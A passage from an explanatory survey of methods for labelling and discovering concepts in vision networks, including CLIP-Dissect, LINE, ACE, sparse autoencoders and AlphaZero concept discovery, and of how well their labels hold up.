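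A high AUC doesn't mean the label is complete. Suppose a unit responds to all dogs but is labeled "chihuahua". Generated chihuahuas will activate it far more than most photographs, so the AUC will be close to 1 even though the label leaves out every other breed. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) found that most of the commonly used measures fail at least one of two basic checks and shouldn't be relied on alone.

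Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, used a stricter test. They measured the correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of the labelled concept across ImageNet's whole validation set, which penalises both missed dogs and false alarms. Having people check every image would have cost about $600 per label, so they selected 90 informative images for each one and corrected the result for the selection. They tested 100 units in a ResNet-50 and 100 in a vision transformer:

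| Method | How it produces a label | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | Picks the concept that best fits the whole range of activations | 0.19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Picks a word with CLIP | 0.16 |
| MAIA | A language model runs experiments on the unit | 0.12 |
| INVERT | Picks a dataset label | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | A language model summarises image captions | 0.12 |

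Even at the best of these correlations, the label accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in a unit's activation. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the raters got about 13 per cent of their judgements wrong, but it is still low.

The winning method chooses from a predefined set of concepts, while the two that let a language model write labels freely did no better than INVERT. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that most methods produce labels that are too specific because they concentrate on the strongest activations. For these units, a fixed vocabulary seems to be less of a problem than trying to summarise a unit's whole behaviour in one phrase. Network Dissection, however, scored poorly in a preliminary automated test, probably because its Broden vocabulary lacks the animal species that ImageNet networks learn.

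More recent methods revise their labels. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) starts with ten ImageNet class names, some of which activate the unit strongly. A language model uses their scores to propose a new label, an image generator draws it, and the network's response gives the next score. After ten rounds and a final attempt at a more general label, the program keeps the label with the highest score. For one unit, "pool table" and "dumbbell" led to "weightlifting", which scored higher than either.

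LINE's winning label came from outside the initial vocabulary for 25 per cent of units. Its average AUC was 0.95, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect in the same test. But the correlation between LINE's labels and the units' activations, as estimated by a model similar to CLIP, averaged only about 0.05. This figure isn't comparable with the correlations from human raters. LINE also depends on its initial labels. It failed to find "graduation attire" for one unit because none of them led to it.

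### Finding groups of image patches

All these methods look for words that fit a unit. Kim also helped to develop ACE, a version of TCAV for discovering concepts. Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, describe the method, which postpones the naming until the end:

1. Collect images of one class and cut each into patches of several sizes, following the visible boundaries.
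2. Run the patches through the network and record their activations in a chosen layer.
3. Group patches with similar activations, and discard those that don't fit well into any group.
4. Treat each group as the example images for a CAV and calculate its TCAV score for the class.
5. Look at the groups with high scores and work out what they show.

In photographs of police vans, for example, patches of asphalt appear in almost every image and form a group. ACE discards a patch of grass that appears in only one image. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool that uses ACE, takes 50 images per class by default and cuts each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 patches. It then sorts the resulting 7,250 patches into ten groups.

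ACE might well have found the hospital tag. If every X-ray of young children has the tag, its patches should form a group, and someone looking at the groups would notice it. A blurred background would be harder to find, since it doesn't correspond to any single patch. The third step drops rare features, and a relation such as "a bed next to a sink" may be split between patches.

The results also depend on how well the network's activations measure similarity. A patch cut out of its photograph is an unusual input, and ACE has to fill the rest of the image with something. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) points out that this filling can bias the concepts ACE finds.

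The last step depends on human vocabulary, because someone has to recognise what a group has in common, as with ELUDE's unnamed directions. But a group that nobody can name still has example images and a TCAV score, so the inventory can at least include it.

### Sparse autoencoders

ACE works on one class at a time and requires concepts to fit inside a patch. Sparse autoencoders have neither restriction. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few directions at a time:

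1. Collect the activations of one layer for a large number of images, without labels. Let *a* be the activations for one image or one position in it.
2. An encoder converts *a* into a list of coefficients, *z*, which is usually much longer than *a*.
3. A decoder multiplies each coefficient by a direction, *d*, and adds up the results:

   *â* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₙ*d*ₙ

4. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to minimise

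   ‖*a* − *â*‖² + *λ*(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + … + |*z*ₙ|)

5. A person or a labelling program looks at the images with the highest coefficients for each direction and gives it a name.

The first term in step 4 penalises errors in rebuilding the activations, and the second pushes most coefficients to zero. The idea is that a photograph shows only a few of the many things a network can recognise, so directions that are rarely active together may correspond to those things.

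*Archetypal SAE* (2025) applies several kinds of sparse autoencoder to four large vision models and measures the reconstruction error and the number of coefficients in use. The error is useful for judging coverage because it measures how much of the layer the directions fail to capture, and it requires no list of concepts. But a small error doesn't mean people can name the directions or that the network uses them as separate concepts.

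Training the same autoencoder twice on the same data may also produce different concepts, according to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). One run might represent cars with separate directions for wheels and windows, while another uses a single direction for the whole car. Both could rebuild the activations about equally well, yet they would give different inventories of the same network.

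*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to the encoder, which calculates all the coefficients in a single pass. Suppose the two directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activations are (1.2, 1.6), exactly twice the second direction. The simplest encoder, which projects the activations onto each direction, would give coefficients of 1.2 and 2, wrongly indicating that the first concept is present. A trained encoder can correct for some of this overlap, but generally not all of it if there are more directions than units.

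Choi and colleagues instead search for the best coefficients for each set of activations separately, which would give 0 and 2 here. On artificial data with known directions, their method recovered them almost perfectly in 16 settings. In four tests on real vision and language data, its directions were 17.6 per cent more consistent between runs than the average for six types of sparse autoencoder, and its coefficients were 35.9 per cent more consistent. These percentages don't show how stable the inventory is. If they are relative gains, a consistency of 0.60 would rise to about 0.71, and many directions could still change.

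Two runs could make the same mistake, so consistency between them doesn't establish that a direction is a concept. Researchers still have to test whether changing the activations along the direction affects the network's answers. Naming the directions is a separate problem, because a program like CLIP-Dissect can only use words in its vocabulary. Oikarinen and colleagues expect language-model descriptions to work better for these directions than for ordinary units, because the directions more often represent a single concept, but their study didn't include any such directions.

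### Concepts from chess that people had not learned

A network could also represent something that people have never noticed. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, is a good place to look because it learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched its activations for new concepts and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

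1. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with a worse line that it had also considered. They then looked for a direction *v*, with as few non-zero weights as possible, that gave the better line a higher value:

   *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

   Here *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activations for positions along the better and the worse line.

2. To check that a direction represented something learnable, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions where the direction's value was high. They kept the direction only if this version then chose AlphaZero's move more often in new positions of the same kind.

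3. To check that it was new, they tested whether activations from AlphaZero's games could reproduce the direction better than activations from human games could.

4. Four top grandmasters tried to find the best moves in a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new positions based on the same concepts.

All four players did better in the last round. They learned from examples, so nobody had to name the concepts or explain them in words. But the study was small and had no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from getting used to AlphaZero's general style. A further study could separate these effects by teaching some players with randomly chosen AlphaZero positions and checking whether they improved as much.

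This method still depends on human knowledge, because it counts a concept as new if it is absent from a collection of human games. Chess also makes concepts unusually easy to test, since a player who understands one should find better moves. An image classifier has no equivalent of a better move for people to learn. Researchers could instead show people example images for a direction and ask which of two new images has the higher value along it, much as Zimmermann and colleagues did with units. People could pass this test without having a word for what they learned.

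Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing words for concepts that don't yet have them. Each word should be general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to convey something precise. Vision research already has a few such terms, including Olah and colleagues' "high-low frequency detector", and other researchers can now look for these detectors in other networks.

A new word doesn't guarantee that people understand the concept, though. If Mu and Andreas had coined a term for a unit that responds to cradles, buses and fire escapes, the term would have made the unit sound coherent whether or not the unit responded to vertical rails. People who learn a new word should be able to predict which new images will activate the unit, including images chosen to rule out simpler explanations.

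### Coverage, names and tests compared

| Approach | What it can find | Where the names come from | How researchers test the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | Labelled objects and broader classes | Wikipedia | Images from a search engine |
| MILAN and CLIP-Dissect | Whatever the captioner or CLIP can describe | Human descriptions or a word list | Generated images and human raters |
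| ACE | Patches that recur within a class | A person, afterwards | TCAV scores |
| Sparse autoencoders | Directions that help to rebuild the activations | A person or a labelling program, afterwards | Reconstruction error and repeated training |
| Concept discovery in AlphaZero | Directions that separate better from worse play | No names needed | A weaker network and grandmasters |

The unit for vertical rails would be a fair test of the methods for vision networks. Concept induction would probably fail, because the people who labelled the photographs named cradles and buses rather than rails. MILAN is more likely to succeed, since it has already described another unit as responding to long, thin objects. CLIP-Dissect would need a suitable word on its list and might return "fence" instead. ACE could collect patches of rails if they were common in one class, while a sparse autoencoder could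 find a direction for them even if they were spread over many classes. With either method, a person would still have to recognise the rails in the pictures.
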